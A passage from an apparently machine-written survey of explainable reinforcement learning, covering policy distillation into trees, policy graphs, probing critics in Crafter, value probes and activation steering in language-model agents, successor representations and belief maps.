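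Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure, which makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network with a readable controller. But a copy that earns 198% of the original policy's return is not a successful explanation of it, because the copy picks a different action in more than a quarter of the states and evidently flies better.

Neither a copy's agreement with the original policy nor its reward shows whether it depends on the same inputs. If the lamp and the sign always hang over the same door, a tree that checks the sign will agree perfectly with a network that uses only the lamp, and it will earn the same reward. An experimenter has to separate the two objects to find out which one each policy uses.

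A tree is also only as readable as its features. One path through the LunarLander tree fires the main engine if the craft is descending and not rotating much to one side. In Ms. Pac-Man, the features are 16 numbers that a network computes from the screen. One path chooses action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08. That rule is easy to follow but doesn't explain much, and Qian and colleagues list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation. They also print only three levels of each tree but report returns for the full trees.

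A simplified copy of a policy can describe what the agent does across many states if people can interpret the copy's features. It doesn't give an action's expected outcome or compare the action with an alternative.

### Policy graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, add what happens next. Their abstracted policy graph groups similar states into nodes, each labelled with the agent's action, and connects the nodes with arrows that give the probability of moving from one to another. The algorithm needs the policy, its value function and a sample of observed steps:

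1. Discard the steps where the current policy would have acted differently, and group the rest by action.
2. For each yes-or-no feature in each group, compute its importance as the difference between the average V with and without the feature, times √(p₀p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states without and with it.
3. Split a group in two on the most important feature, and repeat until no importance exceeds a threshold.
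4. Count how often a step from each group leads to each other group.

If half the states in a group have some feature, and the average value is 8 with it and 4 without it, the feature's importance is (8 − 4) × √0.25 = 2. With a threshold of 1, the algorithm splits the group.

Topin and Veloso tested this in an artificial manufacturing task, where making one item can require others. In one example, a node contains all the states in which items 2 and 3 are present, and its action is to make item 1. Items 2 and 3 are what item 1 actually requires, so a supervisor could check that the agent is handling the requirements properly. The graphs stayed small, growing more slowly than the number of items while the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion. They also predicted the agent's later actions correctly when the task was deterministic, and gradually less well when it wasn't.

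These policies and values came from an exact calculation, so the tests don't show how well the method works when a neural network's errors are present. The grouping also has the value ambiguity that Yau and colleagues identified. If two states have the same action and the same value but lead to different places, the algorithm may group them together. The graph would then show a 50% chance of each destination, although the outcome from each state is certain.

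When the groups of states are good, a policy graph describes outcomes in terms of states rather than a single number. But like a rollout, it doesn't show what the agent learned to expect.

### Perturbing actions to explain reward

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look at why a policy does well or badly over a whole episode. They add a small random shift to every action the policy chooses and record the states, actions and total reward. They then fit a much simpler model in which a single cause Z affects the total reward Y:

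Y = αZ + noise

Z is a sum of contributions, one from each variable at each time step, such as a pendulum's angle halfway through the episode. A second function converts the shifts in the actions into a shift in Z. Training adjusts both functions so that the simple model responds to the shifts roughly as the full simulation does. Researchers can then plot the contributions to see which angles, speeds or actions go with high or low reward, and at what times.

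They tried this on policies that swing a pendulum upright. One policy did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For another, according to the model, more negative torque late in the episode would help. In the recordings, that policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then swung it through a full turn to get it back up.

A simulated table tennis robot tended to get low rewards when it swung its arm forward too early, and when the ball travelled towards the outside of the table or bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern. The experimenters changed only the robot's actions, so the findings about the ball come from ordinary differences between launches.

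These findings are useful to an engineer, but they explain the reward rather than the choice of action. Clockwise can be better in the pendulum policy's results even if nothing in its network represents "clockwise is better". Kekić and colleagues prove that the simple model is unique only for a certain class of systems and only when it fits exactly. Their shifts suit continuous actions such as torque, but a game with separate buttons would need a different kind of perturbation.

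### Do people find whole-policy explanations useful?

The "fact" and "foil" comparison and the finding that people tend to prefer explanations of a whole policy both come from *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018). The finding is based on a pilot survey of 82 people, who saw pairs of example explanations for an agent crossing a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. They picked the explanation in each pair that most helped them understand the agent, and afterwards were asked what had guided their choices. They also preferred explanations that gave plenty of information.

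The survey is evidence of what people like, but it didn't test whether they understood the agent any better. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, which may have made explanations of it seem trivial.

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) measured how well participants could predict an agent's next move in a 20 × 20 maze with the help of a decision tree. A complete tree gave the agent's action at the end of every branch. A contrastive tree gave the action only where it differed from that of "Alice", a player whose simple rule the participants had memorised, and otherwise read "same as Alice". The researchers recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable reading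 such trees.

Complete and contrastive trees each came in a small version with 4 or 5 endpoints and a large one with 9 or 10. People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large, and when the complete tree was the smaller one. They also rated small complete trees as easier than contrastive trees of either size. When the contrastive tree was the smaller one, speed and difficulty did not differ significantly. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two types.

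Almost everyone (98%) could still apply Alice's rule halfway through, so forgetting it doesn't explain the result. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the rule in mind may have been extra work. They also expect that contrastive trees might do better if the complete trees were much larger than those tested.

The agents in this experiment followed randomly generated rules, so their moves had no underlying reason for people to discover. The results therefore favour complete descriptions of small policies, but do not show whether people benefit from seeing where two actions would lead.

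## What do value estimates know, and does the agent act on them?

A decision tree copied from a policy leaves out how much reward the agent expected. The critic estimates this as a single number, so researchers have to experiment to find out what the number depends on. One way is to change only one fact about the state and see whether the estimate goes up or down.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this with an agent that plays a survival game. They argue that its critic contains an implicit world model, although nobody trained it to predict what happens next.

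### Editing one fact in a Crafter state

The game is Crafter, which Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. It resembles a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters, and has to eat, drink and sleep. There are 22 achievements, and each gives a reward of 1 the first time the player reaches it in an episode. Losing a health point gives a reward of −0.1, and regaining one gives 0.1. Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, and mining a diamond requires an iron one.

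Naderi and colleagues used a faster version of the game from Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, where the agent's input is a list of 1,345 numbers describing the nearby cells, the inventory and the player's condition. They trained one agent with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm, for 10 billion steps at γ = 0.99. It has no memory of earlier steps. They then recorded 10,000 episodes and tested the critic on states from them:

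1. Pick states with some property, such as those just before the agent mines its first diamond.
2. Make edited copies of each state that differ only in the facts under test.
3. Use the rules of the game to write down which copies should have higher values. This is the expected ordering.
4. Run the critic on every copy, and count a success only if the whole expected ordering holds. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of states.

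In the diamond test, each state has four versions, with or without the iron pickaxe in the inventory, and with the visible diamonds left in place or replaced by stone. The version with both diamonds and the pickaxe should have the highest value. The iron test is the same, but with iron and a stone pickaxe. In the plant test, a ripe plant, which the agent can eat at once, should be worth more than an unripe one.

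The inventory test came from a pattern in ordinary play, where the critic's estimate starts high and falls to nearly zero as the agent collects achievements. An agent without memory can't count its achievements, but a full inventory suggests that it has already collected most of them. The researchers took one observation from 20% of the way through each episode and one from 80%, and swapped their inventories. The later inventory should lower the value in both scenes.

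The last two tests measure how much a nearby resource adds to the value. For water,

Δ(h,r) = V(water in view) − V(water replaced by grass)

where h is the player's health and r its internal water level. The expected ordering is that Δ(2,0) is above zero and above Δ(2,9), Δ(9,0) and Δ(9,9). In other words, a lake should add most to the value when the player is weak and thirsty. The food test does the same with cows.

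| Test | States | Success rate | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe ranks highest of four | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe ranks highest of four | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant ranks above unripe | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Later inventory lowers the value in both scenes | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25% |
| Water adds most at low health and low water | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23.4% |
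| Cow adds most at low health and low food | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23.4% |

The chance levels assume a critic whose values are unrelated to the edits. Such a critic ranks a particular one of four versions highest a quarter of the time. The inventory test requires two comparisons to go the right way, so the chance of passing is ½ × ½ = 25%, though a critic that responded to inventory in the same arbitrary direction in both scenes would pass half the time. The water test requires Δ(2,0) to be positive and the largest of four differences. If each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, all four are negative 1 time in 16, so the chance of passing is ¼ × 15/16 = 23.4%.

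Every result is far above chance, but a critic can score above chance without having learned the rule the test is named after.

### What a high success rate can hide

A critic could score 100% on the diamond test without linking pickaxes to diamonds. For example, it might add 0.8 to its estimate for a visible diamond and, independently, 0.3 for an iron pickaxe. The four versions of a state would then get 1.1 (both), 0.8 (diamond only), 0.3 (pickaxe only) and 0 (neither), so the version with both would always rank highest. This critic would add the full 0.8 even for an unreachable diamond.

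To detect the rule, one has to check whether the pickaxe adds more when there is a diamond to mine:

[V(diamond, pickaxe) − V(diamond, no pickaxe)] − [V(stone, pickaxe) − V(stone, no pickaxe)]

For the additive critic, this is (1.1 − 0.8) − (0.3 − 0) = 0. The diamond success rate doesn't measure this difference. The inventory test counts somewhat against the additive explanation, because it suggests that possessions generally lower the value. But it changes all 12 inventory entries at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the pickaxe.

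The water and food tests do make this kind of comparison. An additive critic would never pass them, because it would give the same Δ at every health and water level. The 82% success rate here is therefore better evidence than the 96% for diamonds. The critic responds to thirst more reliably than it adjusts that response for health. Water added more at a low water level than at a high one in 98.47% of states where health was 2, but it added more at low health than at high health in only 85.63% of states where the water level was 0.

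The expected ordering may also be wrong. The critic gets no list of past achievements, so a missing iron pickaxe suggests that the reward for making one is still available. Suppose the agent could make the pickaxe in 30 steps and return to the diamond 10 steps later. If the pickaxe reward is still available, the return would be 0.99³⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰ = 1.41, compared with about 1 for an agent that already has the pickaxe and mines the diamond immediately. Naderi and colleagues excluded 21 states where the agent already carried the materials for a new pickaxe, but materials could also be close by on the map. They also report that, for ordinary stone, the critic usually gives a lower value when the agent has the wood pickaxe it needs. That may be a good estimate of future reward, even though it looks like a failure to learn the rule.

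The edited states could also distort the results. In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the expected winner is always the original state, recorded just before the agent collected the item, while every competitor is an edited one. A critic whose estimates tended to drop on unfamiliar inputs would therefore do well whether or not it had learned what the items are worth. Some combinations are rare in play, since this agent makes an iron pickaxe in about 97% of episodes and keeps it. Others may be impossible, as when an inventory swap leaves the agent in a tunnel without the pickaxe it needed to dig it. The critic still outputs an estimate for such a state, but no experience ever corrected that estimate. This is less of a problem in the water and food tests because the researchers set the health and resource levels in all eight versions.

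A simulator would help with both problems. Matthews and colleagues made the game's entire state available as a single object, so an experimenter could edit the state in a way the game allows, run rollouts from it, and compare their average return with the critic's estimate. That measurement would replace a person's guess about the right ordering.

The results also come from one trained agent, so the confidence interval for the diamond test (94.92% to 96.27%) reflects variation between game states but not between training runs.

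### Conditions for reward and predictions of what happens next

Even if this critic has learned when diamonds, water and ripe plants are worth something, it may not have a world model, because a table of values can be right about every condition for reward without containing a prediction of any next state. Naderi and colleagues argue instead that accurate estimates of future reward require an internal grasp of how the environment works.

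If the pantry in the small house is locked, an agent in room L with the key can get the reward of 10 at the next step, so V(L, key) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Without the key it can only enter the closet, so V(L, no key) = 0. In a different house, an agent that reaches L with the key might get 9 immediately and the episode would end, so V(L, key) would also be 9. A critic for either house passes the test "the key makes L more valuable", even though only the first house's agent goes on to a pantry.

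The critic in this experiment isn't given an action and doesn't output a next state, so it isn't an explicit world model. Any world model would have to be in the critic's internal activations, and making edits while recording only the final number can't show that one is there.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about activations from other agents. It compared PPO agents whose policy and critic share most of a network with agents that have a separate network for each, using Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. The measurements included how easily one can tell whether two sets of activations come from consecutive moments, and how easily one can identify the action the agent took between them.

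Separating the networks raised the first measure by 324% for the critic and cut the second by 48%. For the policy, the first fell by 96% and the second rose by 23%. A separate critic's activations therefore contain much more information about which situations follow one another, but less about which action led from one to the next. The critic encodes more than values, and Garcin and colleagues describe it as specialising in value and dynamics. But it still falls short of a world model that could predict what would have happened if the agent had gone right, and they conclude that neither network benefits from keeping everything needed to predict the next step.

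The Crafter results support the more modest conclusion that the critic's estimates respond to several conditions for reward, and that their response to water and food depends on the player's needs in roughly the way it should. Such results are useful for checking a critic for missing or exaggerated influences. They do not test whether the critic could also predict that mining a diamond adds it to the inventory.

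### Why so many episodes ended in lava

Even without edited states, the agent ended 69.0% of the evaluation episodes by walking into lava. The share was 78.0% when it had already collected a diamond and 64.2% when it hadn't.

The rewards explain this. In the version that Naderi and colleagues used, entering lava carried no penalty, while an agent dying slowly from hunger or thirst received −0.1 for each health point it lost. Losing nine points, one every ten steps starting now, would give a discounted return of −0.62. An agent that loses a point now and regains it ten steps later still gets a slightly negative return from the two changes, −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Once few achievements are left, the agent can get a higher return by ending the episode.

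Discounting may explain why this also happened without a diamond. A diamond 200 steps away is worth only 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13, and less if the agent may never find it. The figures from just before the agent entered lava fit this explanation. The critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%, so the agent was usually close to losing health, although its health was still full in 57.2%.

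Hafner lists lava among the ways health can reach zero in the original game, and says that the penalty for lost health already covers dying. By that description, an agent with full health would receive a penalty of 0.9 for entering lava. Matthews and colleagues say they made some subtle changes to the original rules for speed, and the lack of a penalty for dying in lava may be one of them.

Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with a penalty of −2 for death, including death in lava, and left the other rules unchanged. This agent no longer ended episodes this way, and it did better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. This result also comes from a single training run, but changing the reward and retraining tests the cause much more directly than looking at the critic's value estimates.

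It is tempting to say that the agent walked into lava because its critic gave a negative value. But a PPO agent doesn't consult its critic when it chooses an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes the critic as a "learned measuring instrument". During training it supplies the baseline for the advantage,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

and the algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. After training, someone could remove the critic's output and the agent would play exactly as before. A negative estimate just before the lava therefore has the same origin as the agent's behaviour, namely the rewards, but it doesn't produce the step.

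This is also how Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent could run past the wall where its critic's estimate was highest. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic influences the policy during training, largely by changing which situations the agent seeks out and so what data it collects. Editing a critic's input can reveal what shaped the policy, but explaining a particular action requires making the same edits to the policy's input.

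### Action values in language-model agents

A language model that chooses actions has no critic unless someone adds one, but its activations may still contain something like a value. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for action values in the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and in GPT-OSS-20B. They started from the observation that language-model agents often go back and forth between the same places, even after seeing information that favours another move.

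They used two tasks. In Grid, the model has to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map within 24 steps. It can see only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell it has seen so far. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits an instruction and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for its purchase.

The researchers trained linear probes on activations recorded before the model began its answer. For Grid, the correct value of a move was minus the length of the shortest remaining path on the known map, with unseen cells counted as free. For WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times after clicking each product and averaged the final rewards. They then tested whether the probe could identify the better of two products.

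The WebShop number is the expected return if the model keeps following its own policy, whereas the Grid number is calculated as if the agent takes the best route from then on. The smaller Qwen model falls far short of that, reaching the goal on only 12.64% of maps.

Luo and colleagues then checked the probe and the model's preferred action in the same states:

| Task and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only policy right | Both wrong |
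|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

This gap has been called value–policy dissociation. In Grid, the probe picks a best move almost every time, while the policy is wrong in between a third and three fifths of states. For the smaller Qwen model, the probe is right in 97.9% of states and the policy is wrong in 58.6%. Only the probe is right in 58.3% of states, and only the policy is right in 1.8%. This contrast follows almost entirely from how accurate each one is. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect only the probe to be right in 0.979 × 0.586 = 57.4% of states, so the result to explain is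 the probe's accuracy.

The WebShop figures are harder to interpret. The policy was right in 49% to 55% of states, about the same as choosing between two products at random. Some of its apparent errors may be due to noise in the labels. If the final rewards had a standard deviation of 0.4, an average over 40 continuations would have a standard error of about 0.06, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.09. The labels would often rank two products the wrong way round if their values differed by less than that. Noise can't explain all the errors, because the probe still agrees with the labels in at least 80% of states.

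### Two ways to steer the model

If the probe has found a value that the model uses, changing that value should change the action. Luo and colleagues tried two interventions on the activations.

The first method edits along the direction of the probe's weights, which changes the probe's reading fastest. The researchers computed the smallest edit that would make the reading favour a chosen action by a given amount. This edit had little effect on the model's preferences at any layer. In case it was too small, they also tried one in the same direction that was as large as the second method's. The larger edit raised the preference for the chosen action at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

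The second method, Natural Value Transport, starts from changes that occur when the input changes. In Grid, the researchers took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was an obstacle in one and free in the other. They recorded the change in activations Δh and the change in the probe's value estimates Δv, and fitted a matrix B that predicts the first from the second:

minimise Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

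The last term discourages large entries in B. To favour an action, they chose a change in value δv and added a multiple of Bδv to the activations. In WebShop, each pair was two products on the same page. This method shifted preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits from a scrambled version of the method reproduced the pattern.

A network with two units can show why the methods differ. Suppose that when left becomes better by 1, unit 1 always rises by 1 and unit 2 rises by 3 on average, but unit 2 also varies for many other reasons. A probe gets its best reading from unit 1, so it ignores unit 2. If later layers use only unit 2 to choose the action, pushing along the probe's direction changes the reading but not the action. Natural Value Transport learns the average change, (1, 3), so it also moves unit 2. The results fit this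 explanation but don't establish that it holds in these models.

In a final experiment, the probe picked an action at each step and Natural Value Transport pushed the model towards it. Out of 100 new Grid maps, the number solved rose from 14 to 30 for the smaller Qwen model, from 58 to 64 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 for the larger Qwen model. Average WebShop rewards for the same three models, in the same order, rose from 0.473 to 0.501, from 0.417 to 0.458 and from 0.358 to 0.452. Some of the improvement in Grid may have come from another part of the procedure, which replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the highest-scored valid move.

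### Does the probe find a value or compute one?

Suppose the input in the hall of the small house lists the rewards, 10 in the pantry and 6 in the office. A network copies both numbers into its activations and then heads for the lamp. A researcher trains a linear probe on these activations to predict the difference in value between the two doors. The probe can learn to multiply each reward by 0.81 and subtract, which gives the correct answer of 3.24. But the network stored the two rewards and never calculated this difference itself.

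Something similar could happen in Grid. The prompt contains the position, the goal and the known obstacles, and Luo and colleagues' probes recovered the complete 25-cell map from the activations in 72% to 80% of cases. The value probe was also trained on the correct answers for 1,200 maps.

Their best argument against this is that the probe works when the agent has to go around an obstacle. Manhattan distance, the number of steps to the goal if nothing were in the way, gives the wrong ranking there. A weighted sum can't compute shortest paths in general from a list of cells, so the model must have done part of the computation. But the prompt also states which neighbouring cells are blocked, and on a 5 × 5 map a weight for "obstacle above" may be enough to get many of the rankings right. Unlike the probe, neither Manhattan distance nor the word-matching baseline in WebShop learns from training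 data. A fairer comparison would be a linear model trained on the same answers but given the contents of the prompt instead of the activations. If it did nearly as well, there would be little reason to think the language model had computed the values.

The steering results don't settle this either. Turning a free cell into an obstacle changes the map as well as the value of a move, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may alter more than value information. Natural Value Transport might work by adding information such as "the way up is blocked", which a model could act on without comparing any values. The gains in the final experiment are also ambiguous, because the probe that chose the direction was trained on correct shortest paths, so some of the skill may have come from the researchers' labels.

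The experiments show that the information needed to rank actions can be present even when the model picks a worse one, and that some edits related to value can improve its choices. To test whether the model ordinarily uses a value, an experimenter could remove the readable value from the activations while preserving the map as far as possible, then count how many of the model's good moves turn into bad ones.

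## What does splitting a value into expected future states explain?

Finding out what a value depends on takes many experiments because the agent stores only a total. An agent can store the parts instead. One method splits the value by the states the agent expects to visit, so that the hall's 8.1 comes with an entry for the pantry. Other methods split it by time step or by type of reward.

### The successor representation

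Fix a policy and let T be the table of one-step probabilities under it, so T(s,s′) is the probability that an agent in s will be in s′ one step later. Multiplying T by itself gives T², the probabilities for two steps ahead. If r is the list of rewards for each state, the expected reward is r now, Tr after one step and T²r after two. The value is the discounted sum:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

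The identity matrix I counts the agent's current state. The table M is the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Its entry M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ from s. For γ below 1, the series sums to (I − γT)⁻¹, just as 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x) for a number x between −1 and 1.

Dayan wanted a representation that would help an agent generalise, on the principle that two states are alike if they have similar successors. An agent can learn M by temporal-difference learning without working out T. The update is the usual one, except that the reward is replaced with 1 for the current state and 0 for every other state.

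M has one row per state, and the hall's row is computed under the policy, which goes left. To compare the two doors, we need a row for each action, computed for an agent that takes that action first and then follows the policy.

| Room | Left | Right | Difference | Difference × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| P | 0.81 | 0 | +0.81 | +8.1 |
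| O | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −4.86 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3.24, the gap between the two Q-values. The agent goes left because that leads to the pantry, which has a higher reward than the office it would reach by going right. This explanation doesn't require a simulator.

It also handles ties, such as when the office reward is also 10. The two rows still lead to different rooms, and the hall's row in M shows which room the agent is going to.

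### Features instead of rooms

A row with an entry for every state is unreadable if there are millions of states, and impossible to write down if the states are continuous. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with a short list of features φ, such as how much food a room contains. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted totals of each feature, and so

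Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

If each possible transition has its own feature, equal to 1 when that transition happens and 0 otherwise, the result is essentially the successor representation.

Suppose the pantry has 5 units of food and no company, the office has 1 unit of food and 4 of company, and the weights are 2 for food and 1 for company. The rewards are then 10 and 6, as before. But an agent could get the same rewards from two mixed features: food plus company, with a weight of 1.5, and food minus company, with a weight of 0.5.

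| Feature | Weight | ψ for left | ψ for right | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2 | 4.05 | 0.81 | +6.48 |
| Company | 1 | 0 | 3.24 | −3.24 |
| Food + company | 1.5 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 0 |
| Food − company | 0.5 | 4.05 | −2.43 | +3.24 |

Each pair of features gives the correct gap of 3.24. The first pair gives a sensible explanation, in which the extra food outweighs the lost company. With the second pair, the doors are equal on one feature, so the whole gap comes from the other. Nothing in the rewards favours the first pair, so an agent that learns its own features may well learn a mixture that has no name.

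Learned features can still work very well. Barreto and colleagues tested agents in a four-room environment with three classes of object, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps. One agent had features that predicted the rewards perfectly, and others learned theirs from data collected in the first 20 tasks. The agents with learned features seemed to reach good performance faster. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because the learned features are active almost everywhere, which gives the agent more to learn from. But features that are active almost everywhere are hard to name, which makes them poorly suited to explaining the agent.

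### Belief maps

The successor representation describes where a policy leads, but explaining a Q-learning agent calls for the future states that actually went into its Q-values, including any mistakes. Yau and colleagues collect these states during training because their proof about value ambiguity showed that the states cannot be recovered from the values afterward.

Each state-action pair gets its own belief map H(s,a), a table of expected discounted visits to every state-action pair. Whenever the algorithm updates a Q-value, it updates the map in the same way:

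Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[R(s,a) + γQ(s′,a\*)]

H(s,a) ← (1 − α)H(s,a) + α[1(s,a) + γH(s′,a\*)]

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, and 1(s,a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else.

In the first section, an agent with α = 0.2 walked from L into the pantry when it had learned the pantry's value but not L's. The map for that move gets an entry of 0.2 for L and 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 for the pantry. Multiplying the entries by the rewards gives 0.18 × 10 = 1.8, which is the new value of L.

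Theorem 2 in Yau and colleagues' paper generalises this. If H and Q both start at zero, multiplying a map by the rewards and adding up gives the matching Q-value after every update, not just at the end of training. The proof is by induction. Both sides are zero at the start. If they agree before an update, multiplying the second line above by the rewards and adding up turns H(s,a) into the old Q(s,a), 1(s,a) into R(s,a), and H(s′,a\*) into Q(s′,a\*). This gives the first line, so they still agree after the update.

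The theorem requires tables that start at zero and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. In blackjack the result also depends on the dealer's hand, so Yau and colleagues added four states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. If the map starts with random entries, it may disagree with the Q-values at first, though it eventually converges to the right visit counts. A deep network starts with random weights, so the first step of the proof by induction fails and the map is not guaranteed to agree with the Q-values. Yau and colleagues warn that a map from a deep network could attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

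Even in a table, checking that a belief map adds up correctly is a weak test of the map. Room L has no reward, so we could set its entry to any number without changing the total. In blackjack, only the final outcomes have rewards, so the sum can't reveal errors in the card totals along the way. The better reason to trust a belief map is that it comes from the same updates, in the same order, as the Q-values.

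The agent still chooses by comparing Q-values and does not use the belief map, so deleting the map after training would not change its behavior. The map is therefore a record of what went into the Q-values.

### Blackjack, cart-pole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three standard tasks. The maps' main use is finding a mistaken expectation behind poor play, as in the earlier comparison of two blackjack agents. In another blackjack example, the agent's cards total 10 and the dealer shows a 7. The map for taking a card has little weight on low totals and a peak at 20, partly because so many cards count as ten. The map shows that the agent expects to keep drawing until it has a high total.

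In cart-pole, the researchers divided the positions and speeds into 162 states and trained one agent by Q-learning and another by a Monte Carlo method, which learns from complete returns. For state 79, they subtracted one action's map from the other's. The Monte Carlo agent preferred to push right, and its maps suggested that going left risked drifting towards the edge. The Q-learning agent preferred left, and its maps suggested that going right could lead to failure.

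Both explanations sound reasonable, yet they support opposite actions. Each could be faithful to what its agent learned to expect, but they can't both be right about which action is better in cart-pole. Yau and colleagues say their explanations apply to a single agent and may not carry over even to one trained in a similar way.

In the taxi task, the agent drives to a passenger, picks them up and takes them to a destination. At the start, the map of expected future states overlays several possible routes, including both the outward and return journeys. As the episode goes on, these narrow to the shortest path to the goal. The maps also showed a case where the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck in the same state. With deep networks, the comparisons were noticeably fuzzier, though the expected routes looked similar.

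The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, so a Q-table has 3,000 entries. Each entry needs its own map of 3,000 entries, which makes 9 million in total. Doubling the number of states doubles the size of the Q-table but quadruples the total size of the maps.

Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits small problems that are easy to draw. For larger ones, they suggest mapping human concepts instead of states, so that a chess program's move could be explained by the pinned knight it is expected to produce. This resembles using successor features that people have chosen for their meaning.

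### Order and reasons

A taxi map that overlays two journeys shows where the agent expects to go but not when. A single number doesn't show the timing either. With γ = 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to reach the pantry in two steps or has a 90% chance of reaching it in one. In Yau and colleagues' blackjack and cart-pole experiments, γ was 1, so the entries carried no information about time.

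Someone with the whole table can recover more. Since M = (I − γT)⁻¹, we can rearrange to get

T = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

which gives the one-step probabilities under the policy, and from those the order of the states. But this requires a fully learned table with accurate entries. For the taxi's belief maps it would mean inverting a table with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns.

Expected visits also don't explain why the agent expects them. The closet's entry in the hall's row is 0 because the policy never picks the closet door, but it would also be 0 if someone had bricked up the closet. The agent expects food in the pantry because it found some there in past episodes, but the map averages those episodes together, as the Q-value did.

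### Splitting a value by time step

Temporal Reward Decomposition, a method from Towers and colleagues, shows when an agent expects rewards but not in which states. It replaces each Q-value with a list of the discounted rewards expected at each of the next N steps, plus one entry for the total of all later rewards. The entries add up to the Q-value because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

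An entry can cover several steps to save space. Here is the earlier example of the drone that chose four coins over a treasure chest, with the steps grouped in pairs.

| Steps from now | Down to the coins | Up to the chest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.95 | 0 | +0.95 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.76 | 0 | +1.76 |
| 4 and later | 0.81 | 3.26 | −2.45 |
| Total (Q-value) | 3.52 | 3.26 | +0.26 |

The drone gives up 2.45 later for 2.71 sooner. The table doesn't mention coins or a chest, so a person has to supply those.

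During training, the first entry moves towards the reward the agent has just received. Each later entry moves towards γ times the previous entry in the next state's list, because a reward four steps from now will be three steps away after the next move. When Towers and colleagues trained only the total, the lists did not converge to the right ones, as one might expect, since many lists have the same sum.

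They applied the method to Atari agents that others had trained with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In one run with 25 future steps, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout (compared with 387 for the originals), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). Training was about 10% slower.

In Space Invaders, the lists showed an expected reward every 8 or 9 steps. The near rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while the later ones were spread over several steps because the agent was less certain when they would come. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. The expected reward came slightly later if the agent waited, and after that the two lists were the same. Firing now or a moment later therefore made almost no difference, so the agent's choice may not have a deep reason behind it.

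These lists describe the retrained agent, though, not the original. The retrained agent learned partly by imitating the original and partly from its own experience. Its Q-values were close to the original's, but because of value ambiguity, the two agents could still expect different sequences of rewards.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) presents a method that learns the outcomes expected at each future step, for the chosen action and for its alternatives. This keeps the order of outcomes, which a belief map loses, but takes more storage. A full taxi map for each of the next 20 steps would need 180 million entries, so in practice one would track a few outcomes that people care about.

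### Splitting a value by type of reward

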